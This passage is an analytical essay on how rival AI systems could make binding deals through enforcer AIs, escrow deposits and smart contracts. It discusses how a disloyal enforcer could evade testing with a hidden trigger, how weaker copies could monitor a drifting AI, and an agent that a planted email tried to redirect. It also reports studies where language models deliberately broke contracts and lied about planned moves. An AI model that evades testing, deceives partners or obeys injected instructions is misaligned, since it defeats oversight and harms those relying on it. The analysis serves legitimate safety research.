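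One remedy is to reset the enforcer often to a state that the parties have thoroughly tested. This gives its goals little time to drift, and the testers only need to consider short periods of work. But a reset enforcer forgets what it has seen, so it could miss sabotage that takes months unless it keeps records, and A may be able to influence those records. A trick that worked once will also work again after each reset to the same state.

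For work that needs a long memory, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes supervision by less experienced copies of the AI. They might not be able to judge every decision, but they could stop catastrophic ones. They could also check for drift using an accurate summary of what the experienced copy now intends. If a fresh copy is confident that those intentions break a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced copy has probably drifted.

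The parties could also retest the enforcer in simulated crises, including ones where betrayal would be advantageous. Testers at least as capable as the enforcer would know which clues might reveal the test and could remove them, but B may be much less capable than the enforcer. Like a planted backdoor, a disloyal enforcer could also wait to act until it receives a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a huge number.

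*AGI and Lock-in* suggests extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, along with tools that read the AI's internal computations. Majority decisions among copies of the AI can also cancel out effectively random drift, but not drift that affects every copy in the same way.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. The argument assumes that the AI systems already share the institution's goals. Resetting a disloyal enforcer would only restore its disloyalty. The paper says that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, but it expects a solution to be possible with enough time and effort.

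Building an enforcer with no goals beyond the deal also requires solving alignment. If A and B are misaligned AIs, they face the same alignment problem that their human makers failed to solve. Off-switches, shared keys and expiry dates don't require a full solution, but someone must be able to stop an enforcer that resists. Having several enforcers monitor one another works only if enough of them are loyal or gain by exposing the others.

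The strength model also makes the alignment problem harder. *AGI and Lock-in* is optimistic partly because a dominant institution could prevent others from using unaligned AI, so it could use slow and expensive alignment methods without falling behind. An enforcer weaker than A and B combined doesn't have that protection. If A and B grow from strengths of 60 and 40 to 180 and 120, the gap between them grows from 20 to 60, and an enforcer with a strength of 50 can no longer protect B. The enforcer has to grow with them, and each upgrade could change its goals.

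## Escrow: putting resources at stake

An escrow holder can be much weaker than an enforcer, because it never has to fight A or B. But escrow can't deter very large betrayals, because A can't lose more than it has deposited.

### How large the deposit must be

Suppose that each party to the data-centre deal deposits an amount *D*. If a party breaks the deal, the holder detects this and takes its deposit with probability *p*. If a party is honest, the holder takes its deposit by mistake with probability *q*. When B keeps the deal, A expects 3 − *qD* from keeping it and 5 − *pD* from breaking it. Keeping the deal is at least as good for A if

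(*p* − *q*)*D* ≥ 2.

If B breaks the deal, A gains only 1 by breaking it too, so the same deposit is more than enough. A therefore does best by keeping the deal, whatever it expects B to do. The earlier condition for penalties, that *dF* must be more than 2, applies when the enforcer never punishes an honest party.

If the holder catches 80 percent of breaches and wrongly punishes 5 percent of honest parties, *D* must be at least 2.67. The table shows how this minimum changes as the holder catches fewer breaches, with wrongful punishment still at 5 percent.

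| Chance of catching a breach | Smallest deposit that works | Honest party's expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.22 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 4.44 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 13.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 40 | 2 |
| 5% | none | – |

At 10 percent, an honest party expects 3 − 2 = 1, the same as with no deal. So in this example, the deal is worth joining only if the holder is more than twice as likely to punish a cheat as to punish an honest party.

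Social scientists call a pledge of this kind a hostage, even when it is not a person. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, finds the same lower limit in a more general model. If an honest owner can lose the hostage through bad luck, its value also has an upper limit, because the owner will refuse to post one that is too valuable.

Raub also counts what A loses by being unable to use its deposit. If that loss is a tenth of the deposit's value in each round, A loses another 1.33 on a deposit of 13.33. Together with the expected loss of 0.67 from mistakes, this again leaves A no better off than without a deal. At that rate, the holder has to catch more than 20 percent of breaches for A to gain from the deal.

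A's willingness to give up the use of its chips can be evidence about its plans. An AI that is preparing an attack wants its chips available, so it gives up more by locking them up for a year than a peaceful one would. In Raub's model, posting a hostage can signal reliability only if a reliable party gives up less by posting it than an unreliable one does.

### When a deposit no longer deters

The formula assumes that A will still value its deposit after breaking the deal, that A can't take it back, and that A owns enough to post it. A betrayal that wins A everything can make all three false.

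Suppose A and B each own 10, and a successful attack gives A everything B has. With the same detection rates of 80 and 5 percent, A would have to deposit 13.3, which is more than it owns. Losing the deposit might also matter little to A after it wins. It could replace forfeited chips with B's, and money is worth little if there is nobody left to buy from. A would also be much stronger, perhaps strong enough to take the deposit from the holder.

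Large deposits reduce what A can win, as long as the holder can protect them. If A and B each deposit *D* out of their 10, A can seize only the 10 − *D* that B has kept. The deposit then has to satisfy 0.75*D* ≥ 10 − *D*, so *D* must be at least about 5.7. Each party has enough to deposit that much, but more than half of what it owns would sit idle.

### Who receives a forfeited deposit

The holder could destroy a forfeited deposit or give it to the victim. If A breaks the deal while B keeps it, being entitled to A's deposit of 2.67 raises B's expected payoff from 0 to 2. That is more than the 1 B would get with no deal, so B risks much less by cooperating. Raub reports that compensation of this kind has had a strong effect on trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments.

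But compensation also gives B a reason to invent a breach or provoke one. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied this danger in trade. A supplier that builds special equipment for one buyer loses money if the buyer cancels, so the buyer may offer a "hostage", something valuable that it forfeits by cancelling. If the supplier wants the hostage, it may try to make the buyer cancel. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage, and who should send the one the other side is less tempted to keep.

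In Raub's modern example, an employee who buys a house near a new job will lose money by leaving early. The employer gains nothing from the house, so it has no reason to force the employee out. An AI might similarly post an archive that only it can use. A would prefer to post something useless to B, while B would prefer something that could make up for its losses.

### Why two AIs can't simply swap digital goods

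Some deals require a swap as well as a promise about future conduct. A might offer B the details of a software flaw in return for an encryption key. Whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, point out that digital goods make this worse, because the recipient can keep a private copy of anything it's told to return. A and B also can't send at exactly the same moment, because every transmission takes time and either party can interrupt it.

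A fair exchange is one in which an honest party never gives up its item without getting the other's. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties can't sign a contract fairly by a fixed procedure without outside help, and Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner extended the result to exchange in general in 1999. To see why a fixed number of messages fails, suppose that a procedure with ten messages were always fair. Whoever sends the tenth message receives nothing afterwards, so it must already have the other's item. If it withholds that message, fairness requires that the other party already has its item too, so the tenth message is unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the ninth message and every earlier one, so the parties would have to exchange their items without sending any messages, which is impossible.

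Slow networks add another difficulty, because A can't tell whether B has quit or its message is late. But *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that a fair exchange needs an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance, even when messages arrive on time.

Two parties can come close to a fair exchange by swapping encryption keys one bit at a time. If either stops early, both have about the same number of possible keys left to try. This works poorly when one AI has much more computing power than the other. If A has a thousand times as much as B, it can finish in an hour a search that would take B six weeks, so A gains by stopping early.

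The straightforward solution is a third party that collects both items, checks that each matches its description and then passes them on. It can also collect the deposits for a longer deal, and return A's if B never sends one. Chan and colleagues suggest that larger groups of AI agents could use a similar device called an assurance contract. As on the fundraising site Kickstarter, nobody's pledge takes effect unless enough others join.

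### Calling the third party only in a dispute

Handling every exchange would make the third party a bottleneck, so cryptographers developed "optimistic" protocols, which involve it only if something goes wrong. A simple version for signing a contract has three steps:

1. A sends B a locked copy of its signature, which only the third party can open, with a proof that the right signature is inside.
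2. B checks the proof and sends A its own signature.
3. A sends B its signature unlocked.

If A stops after the second step, B sends the locked copy and its own signature to the third party. The third party opens the copy for B and makes sure A has B's signature. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol of this kind in which either player can force a timely and fair end without the other's cooperation. Researchers later examined it with an automated tool and found that a dishonest player could produce inconsistent versions of the contract.

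The method requires goods that the third party can supply or cancel. The third party can cancel a payment, for example, but can't make B forget a secret. A can encrypt a large file and put only the key in escrow, so the third party doesn't have to store the file. If the file turns out to be worthless, the third party can't supply the real one, but Pagnia and colleagues note that it can at least prove who cheated. It could then take A's deposit.

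### Deposits from both sides

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) replaces the third party with a smart contract that holds deposits from both buyer and seller. The seller first publishes the price and a hash of the file for sale, and posts a deposit. The buyer pays the price into the contract and adds a deposit. The seller then sends the encrypted file, and the buyer either accepts it or submits what it received as evidence. The contract compares the hash of that evidence with the published hash to determine who loses a deposit.

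The table applies their rules to a file that costs 10 and is worth 15 to the buyer, with a deposit of 4 from each side.

| What happens | Seller's result | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | +10 | +5 |
| Seller sends the wrong file and buyer proves it | −4 | 0 |
| Seller sends unreadable data | −4 | −14 |
| Seller is honest and buyer complains falsely | +10 | +1 |
| Seller is honest and buyer never replies | −4 | +1 |

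If the seller is honest, the buyer gets 5 for accepting and 1 for doing anything else. The seller expects the buyer to accept, so it does best by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honest trade is the only outcome in which neither side could gain by acting differently at any stage, provided both deposits are above zero.

They acknowledge that their proof does not cover a party willing to lose in order to harm the other. In the example, a seller that sends unreadable data loses 4 but makes the buyer lose 14, because the contract destroys the payment and both deposits. An AI that expects to fight the buyer later could find that attractive. Larger deposits would make spite more expensive, but they would also put more at risk for both sides. If each side deposited 20, the seller would have to lose 20 to make the buyer lose 30.

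A buyer can also extort the seller. Once it has the file, it could demand 5 in return for accepting, and threaten to lock up everything by staying silent. Carrying out the threat would leave the buyer 4 worse off and the seller 14 worse off. A buyer that cares only about its own result wouldn't carry it out, so the seller can normally ignore the threat. But if a commitment device binds the buyer to stay silent unless the seller pays, the seller is better off paying.

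The same problem arises with physical goods. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow contract in which the buyer and seller of an item priced at 10 each deposit 20. Half of the buyer's deposit is payment. When the buyer confirms delivery, the seller withdraws 30 and the buyer 10. A buyer who has the item can still decline to confirm. The paper uses Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, to verify the contract's logic, but only on the assumption that both parties follow the protocol to the end.

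Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's contract can settle disputes by itself because it has the hash of the right file. No hash can show that A left B's machines alone for a year, so in the data-centre deal the contract would need someone to report breaches.

### Time-locked swaps

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari note that swapping assets recorded on blockchains is easier than selling a file, because only the record of ownership has to change. A user known as TierNolan proposed a method for this in 2013. Suppose A and B want to exchange coins on two different blockchains:

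1. A chooses a secret number and locks its coins. B can claim them by supplying the secret within 48 hours, after which they return to A. B sees only a hash of the secret.
2. B locks its own coins using the same hash. A can claim them by supplying the secret within 24 hours, after which they return to B.
3. A claims B's coins, which makes the secret public.
4. B uses the secret to claim A's coins.

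This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the two blockchains do the work of a trusted third party.

If A never claims B's coins, B has to wait a day to get them back, and A has to wait two days for its own. The wait also lets A see how prices move before deciding whether to complete the swap, without paying B for that option. Suppose the coins on each side are worth 10 at the start. By the deadline, B's are equally likely to rise to 12 or fall to 8, while A's stay at 10. A can complete the swap if B's coins rise and let it lapse if they fall, which earns A 1 on average at B's expense.

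The deadlines create a more serious risk. If A claims B's coins just before the first deadline and then keeps B offline for the next 24 hours, A gets its own coins back and ends up with both sets of coins. A longer gap between the deadlines makes this harder but ties up the coins for longer. This kind of swap is therefore dangerous with a rival that is good at attacking networks.

### What AIs could post

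Money is the simplest deposit, since the holder can divide it, return it or pay it to the victim. But AIs can't currently own money legally, so they would have to use an account in someone else's name or digital assets that they control through a key. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent that misunderstands its user might commit funds to something the user does not support. An AI may also value money only as a means to other goals, in which case a deposit deters it only as much as losing the money would set back those goals.

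Computing power is closer to what a rival AI needs. But computing time can't be stored, and a promise of future hours in A's own data centre is worthless if A can refuse to provide them, so A would have to move the chips to a site the holder controls. The holder could rent them out and pass the income to A, which would lower the cost of tying them up. The chips would lose value as better ones came out, so A would have to add to the deposit from time to time.

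Cryptographic keys are easy to hand over, and can be extremely valuable if they unlock money or important data. But if the holder is supposed to punish a breach by deleting A's key, B needs to know that no other copy exists, and A can't prove that it didn't keep one. The holder's trusted hardware could generate the key so that A never has it, but A would then depend on the holder every time it used the key.

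Disclosure can work as a punishment even if A has kept a copy. Raub recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, so both would have a reason to stay silent. A could similarly place a copy of its model weights in escrow. If A broke the deal, the holder would give the copy to B, which could search it for weaknesses or run it for its own purposes.

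The holder would have to check that the weights were real, for example by running them and comparing the results with A's behaviour. A could later retrain itself, which would make the old copy less useful to B. Disclosure also can't be reversed if the finding that led to it was mistaken. Even if the deal ended well and the holder returned the weights, A could not be sure the holder had kept no copy.

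An AI that owns too little for a deposit could pledge future income instead. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate what share of their rewards players must promise each other to make cooperation the best choice for all of them. In the data-centre deal, that share is just over 40 percent. If A breaks the deal and gets 5, it has slightly less than 3 left after paying B, so it does better by keeping the deal. Nobody has to detect the breach, but someone has to measure what A earns and make A pay. Willis and colleagues assume that the players can make binding agreements, which A and B cannot do.

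### An escrow between hostile states

In January 1981 Iran was holding 52 Americans, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither government wanted to act first, so they used Algeria as an intermediary. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), better known as the Algiers Accords, sets out the terms.

1. The United States would arrange the transfer of Iranian cash, securities and about 1.6 million ounces of gold, worth $7.955 billion in total, to an escrow account. The Bank of England held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
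2. Once the assets had arrived, Iran had to let the Americans leave immediately.
3. When Algeria certified that they had left safely, its central bank would tell the Bank of England to release the assets.
4. Of the total, $3.667 billion would go to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans from groups of banks that included American ones. Another $1.418 billion would stay in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed sums. Iran would receive the rest, about $2.87 billion, at once.

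Either government could withdraw with 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified the departure. If the United States gave notice but the Americans left within that time, the assets would still be released. Otherwise they would go back to the United States. This protected Iran from a last-minute American withdrawal and the United States from paying if the Americans never left.

The exchange worked, but it had advantages that a deal between AIs might lack. The departure of 52 people was easy to confirm, so neither government had to trust the other's account of it. The Bank of England held the assets in a third country and acted on Algeria's instructions, so the holder did not decide when to release them. Neither side could gain enough from betrayal to make the escrow irrelevant.

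The longer-lasting financial terms caused more trouble. After the New York bank repaid the loans, some money was left over, and the accords had no explicit rule for it. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986), the balance had reached about $485 million by March 1986, including interest. Iran demanded it back, while the United States argued that the two governments should negotiate. The tribunal found that, because of its general commitment to restore Iran's finances, the United States could not keep money that the agreed purposes did not require.

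The accords also created a separate security account to pay successful claims against Iran. Half of certain later transfers would go into it until it reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. The U.S. Embassy in The Hague (1981) recorded that the two governments had chosen the Dutch central bank to manage the depositary. At a November 1999 hearing before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, Iran argued that it did not have to restore the $500 million minimum because the existing balance would cover any future awards.

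A and B would face the same problem if their deposits lost value or the gain from cheating grew. Once A has received most of what it wanted, it has little reason to add to its deposit. They could instead deposit more than they need at the start, or have the holder release each party's benefits in stages and stop whenever a deposit falls too low.

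## What smart contracts can bind

The hostage escrow of 1981 worked because Algeria and the Bank of England did what they had promised. With a smart contract, a program that many computers run at once carries out the deal instead. The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s. One of his early examples was the vending machine, which dispenses a product to anyone who puts in coins. It is secure as long as breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth.

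In a 1997 essay, Szabo imagined the ideal go-between as a god whom everyone trusts. Each party would send the god its private information, and the god would work out the correct result and reveal nothing else. Szabo argued that cryptography could provide a mathematically guaranteed substitute. The parties' computers would exchange messages to act together as one virtual computer, which would follow the agreed program even if some parties tried to cheat.

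Blockchains execute contracts faithfully but don't keep them secret. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, anyone can read a contract's code and see what it holds. Anyone can also write a second contract whose behaviour depends on the first, which is dangerous.

### How a smart contract runs

1. One party publishes the code on the blockchain, where it receives an address. Both parties can read the code, and nobody can alter it afterwards unless the code itself allows changes.
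2. The parties send digital assets to that address. Neither has a key that unlocks them, so the assets can leave only as the code allows.
3. Someone sends the contract a signed message, such as a request to withdraw. The contract does nothing until a message arrives, even if a deadline has passed.
4. The validators run the code on that message and compare their results. If enough of them agree, the result enters the shared record and the assets move.

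If A ran one of the validators and used it to record a false payout, the other validators would get a different result and reject A's.

A contract for the data-centre deal could look like this:

```
contract DataCentreDeal(A, B, reporter)

  join():             only A or B may call, paying in 2.5
                      once both have paid, the year begins
  leave():            if the other party has not paid after 7 days,
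                      return the caller's 2.5
  report(who_broke):  only the reporter may call, during the year
                      if only A broke the deal, pay B 5
                      if only B broke the deal, pay A 5
                      if both did, return 2.5 to each
                      then close the contract
  finish():           anyone may call, once the year is over
                      return 2.5 to each
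```

This contract can move only the 5 units that A and B have paid in. It cannot detect an attack, so it depends on a reporter, which blockchain developers call an oracle.

Some deals need no reporter because everything they depend on is already on the blockchain. Suppose A and B can each put 10 into a shared project that returns 1.6 times the total, split equally. If both invest, each gets back 16 and gains 6. If only A invests, each receives 8, so A loses 2 and B gains 8. Each does better by letting the other pay, so neither invests. A contract can solve this by collecting 10 from each party and passing the money on only if both have paid. B can then no longer gain 8 from A's money alone, and must choose between gaining 6 and gaining nothing.

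*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies contracts of this kind in general. Each player commits to a rule that makes its action depend on what the others do, such as "invest if they invest". The paper proves that every such game has an equilibrium, and that these rules can sustain efficient outcomes that would be unstable without them. It focuses on investment because a contract that already holds the deposits can carry out the agreed action itself.

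### Payments that make cooperation stable

In the data-centre deal, the contract can only make payments depend on what A and B do elsewhere. If the reporter is always right, a party that breaks the deal while the other keeps it pays the other 2.5. The payoffs change as follows.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 |
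| A breaks the deal | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each party now does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 has this effect, though the deposit must be larger if the reporter is less reliable. Both parties also want to sign, because each expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same construction and proves a much broader result. One player proposes a contract that moves points between players depending on what each does, and any other player can veto it. If everyone can observe everything and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, the players reach the highest possible total in every equilibrium where no player would want to change its plan at any stage.

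The theorem does not specify how the gain is shared, and in its proof the proposer gets all of it. In the data-centre deal, A could charge B a signing fee of just under 2. B would be left with slightly more than 1, which is still better than no deal, and A would get almost 5. Letting both parties propose contracts does not solve this, because each might use its own proposal to improve what it would get by rejecting the other's. The total can then fall short of the maximum. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest capping the payments where fairness matters, though this might reduce the total.

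Contracts that price individual actions are also laborious to write. Willis and colleagues point out that the parties may have to set a payment for every combination of actions in every situation. In their proposal, the parties instead decide once, at the start, what fixed share of their income to promise each other.

### The advantage of committing first

A party can also make a threat by publishing a contract that binds only itself. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own future options. A player can make a threat credible by removing every option except carrying it out. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because the first player could always publish a contract that commits it to nothing.

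*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a simple game in which player B has a coin worth 1 and player A can start a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, B keeps the coin because A would never start a war over it, so A gets 0 and B gets 1. If A can first bind itself to start the war automatically unless it gets the coin, B hands the coin over and the payoffs reverse. A blockchain can't start a war, but the same threat works with money if A can make a contract burn a fund that both players need.

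Even a well-designed escrow can be open to such an attack. Landis and Schwartzbach examined the contract by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari in which buyer and seller both leave deposits. In the earlier example, the buyer pays 10 for a file worth 15, and each side deposits 4. The buyer gains 5 from an honest trade. Suppose the seller first publishes this commitment: "I will send the right file only if you bind yourself to complain about it. Otherwise I will send the wrong file." If the buyer complies, it receives the file but loses its deposit for complaining falsely, so it gains only 1. If it refuses, it gets the wrong file, proves it and recovers its money, so it gains nothing. The buyer therefore complies and ends up 4 worse off than in an honest trade. With deposits above 5, it would do better to refuse, but Landis and Schwartzbach note that the seller could then threaten to send unreadable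 data, which works for a deposit of any size.

The seller earns 10 either way, so it has a reason to attack only if it wants the buyer to lose. Landis and Schwartzbach assume a player of that kind, and a rival AI might well be one. They also show that the attack fails if the buyer cannot bind itself, because the seller then has nothing to demand, so the ability to make commitments can leave a party worse off.

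Another escrow that Landis and Schwartzbach studied resists this attack. The buyer must add a deposit to complain, the seller can add one to contest the complaint, and an outside judge then decides who was honest. A seller that forced a false complaint would risk the judge wrongly siding with the buyer. If the price and the deposits are 10 and the judge errs in 10 percent of cases, either side loses at least 8 by departing from honest trade.

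First-mover attacks can also hurt people outside the group that makes the commitments. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers bidders competing for identical items, much as blockchain users bid to have their transactions recorded. If two slots are for sale and three bidders value a slot at 25, 50 and 75, the two higher bidders in an ordinary auction each pay just over 25 to outbid the lowest.

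If the first bidder can commit before the others, it can threaten to bid just over 50 unless both of them bid almost nothing. Normally nobody would believe this, because the slot is worth only 25 to the first bidder, but a contract makes the threat credible. The second bidder would get nothing by resisting, and the third would get 25. If they both give in, the first bidder gets one slot almost free and the other two draw lots for the other slot. The table shows what each bidder gains on average, ignoring the tiny bids.

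| | Ordinary auction | First bidder commits first | Third bidder commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder (values a slot at 25) | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Second bidder (50) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Third bidder (75) | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Seller's income | 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The third bidder gains if it commits first but loses if the first bidder commits before it. The seller loses nearly everything in both cases. The attack requires bidders to know roughly what the others would pay, and it works best when those amounts are fairly close. Sellers can also use commitments against a buyer. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) models several vendors who offer the same item to an impatient buyer. The first vendor to commit can charge everything the item is worth to the buyer, even though competition should keep the price down.

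These attacks do not depend on faulty code. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) observe in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* that designers usually analyse a contract as if the parties could do only what it provides for. A formal proof can confirm that the contract follows its specification and still miss a threat that A makes through a separate contract. Requiring both signatures helps only in part. Tewolde and colleagues note that, in earlier theory, players who can each promise payments on their own do not reach cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This is one reason later designs take effect only when everyone accepts. The contract above starts only when both parties have paid in, but A could publish another contract that stops A from joining unless B has first agreed to pay A 1.9.

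B can at least check for this problem in advance. When only two parties can commit and each sees the other's moves, an algorithm by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach quickly finds what the first to commit can force the other to accept. With more parties or hidden moves, the calculation soon becomes infeasible. A third party can sometimes cancel a threat by committing before the party making it, but Landis and Schwartzbach give an example where the same third party is powerless if it commits last. They also prove that if a deal is safe when every party can make commitments, it stays safe when fewer of them can.

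### Experiments with enforced contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested their theory on agents that learn by trial and error. In one game, agents score points by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to each other and the apples stop growing. With contracts, an agent could propose that the agents who benefit jointly pay a small amount for each piece of waste removed.

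The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint result at every group size. Agents that could only give each other points fell short of that result, because an unconditional gift leaves the temptation to defect unchanged. In the harder games, agents often settled on a poor contract before they had learned how to act under a good one, so the researchers had them practise under random contracts first, then learn which contracts to propose and accept. Agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller running the whole group in all the harder games except a two-agent game with so much space that selfish agents rarely got in each other's way.

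The researchers designed each contract and left only one number for the agents to negotiate, such as the payment per piece of waste. The software then changed the agents' scores directly, so they could not break a contract.

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues gave language models the harder task of writing the contracts themselves. Each model proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect only if everyone accepted it. In a three-player game about paying for a shared good, 94 percent of the proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. In a game about trust between an investor and a partner, most models' proposals met this standard only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

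Contracts raised the average score to 80 out of 100, but some models benefited more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56, partly because it was sometimes too generous, and the older GPT-4o scored 45. The exact ranking is uncertain because Claude's result varied a lot and each combination of models and game had only three runs. Still, a weaker negotiator may gain little from a contract that works perfectly.

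The form of the contract is another choice. Wyse and colleagues had models negotiate contracts in forms ranging from program code to everyday language. Code can settle a dispute just by running. Everyday language needs someone to interpret it, but it can cover exceptions that are hard to program.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models act as customers and suppliers that could break the contracts they signed because nothing enforced them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than a reference program designed for the game, but they did so by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 percent of games. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches and 56 percent of suppliers' as deliberate. The models kept breaking contracts even when the chance of being able to comply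 rose from 55 to 95 percent, so difficult terms don't explain the breaches. They were much better at protecting themselves, and retaliated against a partner's breach in at least 89.5 percent of the relevant games.

Announcements bind models even less predictably. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models write a private plan, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds of six games. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned more than 90 percent of their broken announcements to be false. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as talk, which produced unequal scores from the first round. A contract in code would remove that misunderstanding, because the consequences would not depend on how each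 model interprets a promise.

In the experiments with enforced contracts, the software that ran the game had access to every move. A blockchain has complete access only to its own records, so the results apply best to deals about digital assets.

### What AI agents can use now

An AI agent can use a blockchain with only a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private, and needs no bank account or legal identity. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that blockchains also suit the small payments agents make. Card processors typically charge at least 30 cents per payment, while an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model.

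One of several tools built for this market is x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It uses the long-neglected web status code 402, "payment required". An agent requests data, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. This is quick, but the agent pays before it knows what it will get.

ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are proposed Ethereum standards that address the lack of trust between agents. ERC-8004 sets up public registers where agents can list their identity, collect feedback and record checks of their work. ERC-8183 defines an escrow for jobs. The client locks up the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator named in advance either releases the money to the provider or returns it to the client. If the job expires, the client can recover the payment.

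The evaluator has the same role as the reporter in the data-centre contract, and can also decide wrongly. For some jobs, a program can replace the evaluator. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the fee in a contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract verifies the proof and pays. This works because a program can check mathematically whether the computation is correct.

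### Checking each action in advance

Smart contracts usually deter breaches by making them expensive, but the proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues are meant to prevent them. Their Airlock blocks any action that lacks a valid proof, and it can cover emails, documents and bookings as well as blockchain assets.

In the system described by Ciliberto and colleagues, the parties state only what must remain true, and the agent has to show that each step preserves it. The usual way to restrict an agent is a list of permitted actions, but whoever writes the list has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a self-driving car. It is easy to say that the car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking would cause a crash.

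In the travel example, the agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, with no set limit for each night. After booking a hotel for 900, it could spend the remaining 1,100 on one booking or 550 on each of two, because it can prove that either choice stays within the budget. It could not book a room for 1,200, because no valid proof exists for that booking.

The same check stops an agent that someone else has manipulated. At one point the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the family's passport to an unfamiliar address, and it tries to obey. The Airlock cannot recognise the trick, but the contract allows the passport to go only to the consulate, so the agent cannot produce a proof and the passport is not sent.

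Some terms call for judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough. For these, the parties choose an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. The agency's favoured hotel gets 5 out of 10, below the required 7. When the agent asks again, it gets the recorded answer. This prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better score, but it also makes a mistaken verdict final.

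The agent can be any model, and neither party has to inspect it. The arrangement also protects the agency, because the Airlock releases the fee for a finished job without needing the family's approval. If the visa office refuses or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

Someone still has to run the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a third party that both sides trust, but also write that anyone may host it, since the parties can use attestation to check which software is running. That may be enough for a deal between a family and a travel agency, but it would be risky for either A or B to be the host. The host would have physical access to the machine and could try to extract the attestation key, which would let it make an altered Airlock look genuine. A neutral host would reduce that danger, but A and B would again both have to trust an institution.

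The parties also have to write the contract in formal language, and they need accurate descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common tasks such as payments, so that parties do not have to write each contract from scratch. In the data-centre deal, a clause could forbid an agent to open any connection to B's machines, and the Airlock could enforce that clause for every agent working inside it. A broader promise not to harm B would need a formal definition of harm. A and B face the same difficulty when they write the specification for an enforcer.

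## Where smart contracts fail

The contract for the data-centre deal holds 5 units and pays them out when a reporter sends it a message. If the message is false, the contract punishes the wrong party. If the code contains a mistake, someone may be able to take the money without any message. If the validators agree to change the blockchain's record, they can undo a payment that the contract made correctly.

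### What a false report is worth

Suppose B keeps the deal and A can bribe the reporter, which serves as the contract's oracle. The table shows each party's gain or loss after the contract pays out.

| What A does | What the reporter sends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deal | Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Keeps the deal | "B broke it" | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Breaks the deal | "A broke it" | 2.5 | 2.5 |
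| Breaks the deal | Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Breaks the deal | "B broke it" | 7.5 | −2.5 |

A does best by breaking the deal and having the reporter blame B, which earns it 4.5 more than honest dealing. The contract is therefore secure against A only if corrupting the reporter costs A more than 4.5. Larger deposits make the contract harder to secure. If each party deposited 5 instead of 2.5, the same trick would earn A 7 more than honest dealing.

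An oracle that serves many contracts has to meet this condition for all of them together. If the cheats in 100 such deals can share the cost of one break-in at the reporter's office, the break-in has to cost more than 450. A break-in may also be cheaper than a bribe, because anyone who steals the reporter's signing key can send messages in its name.

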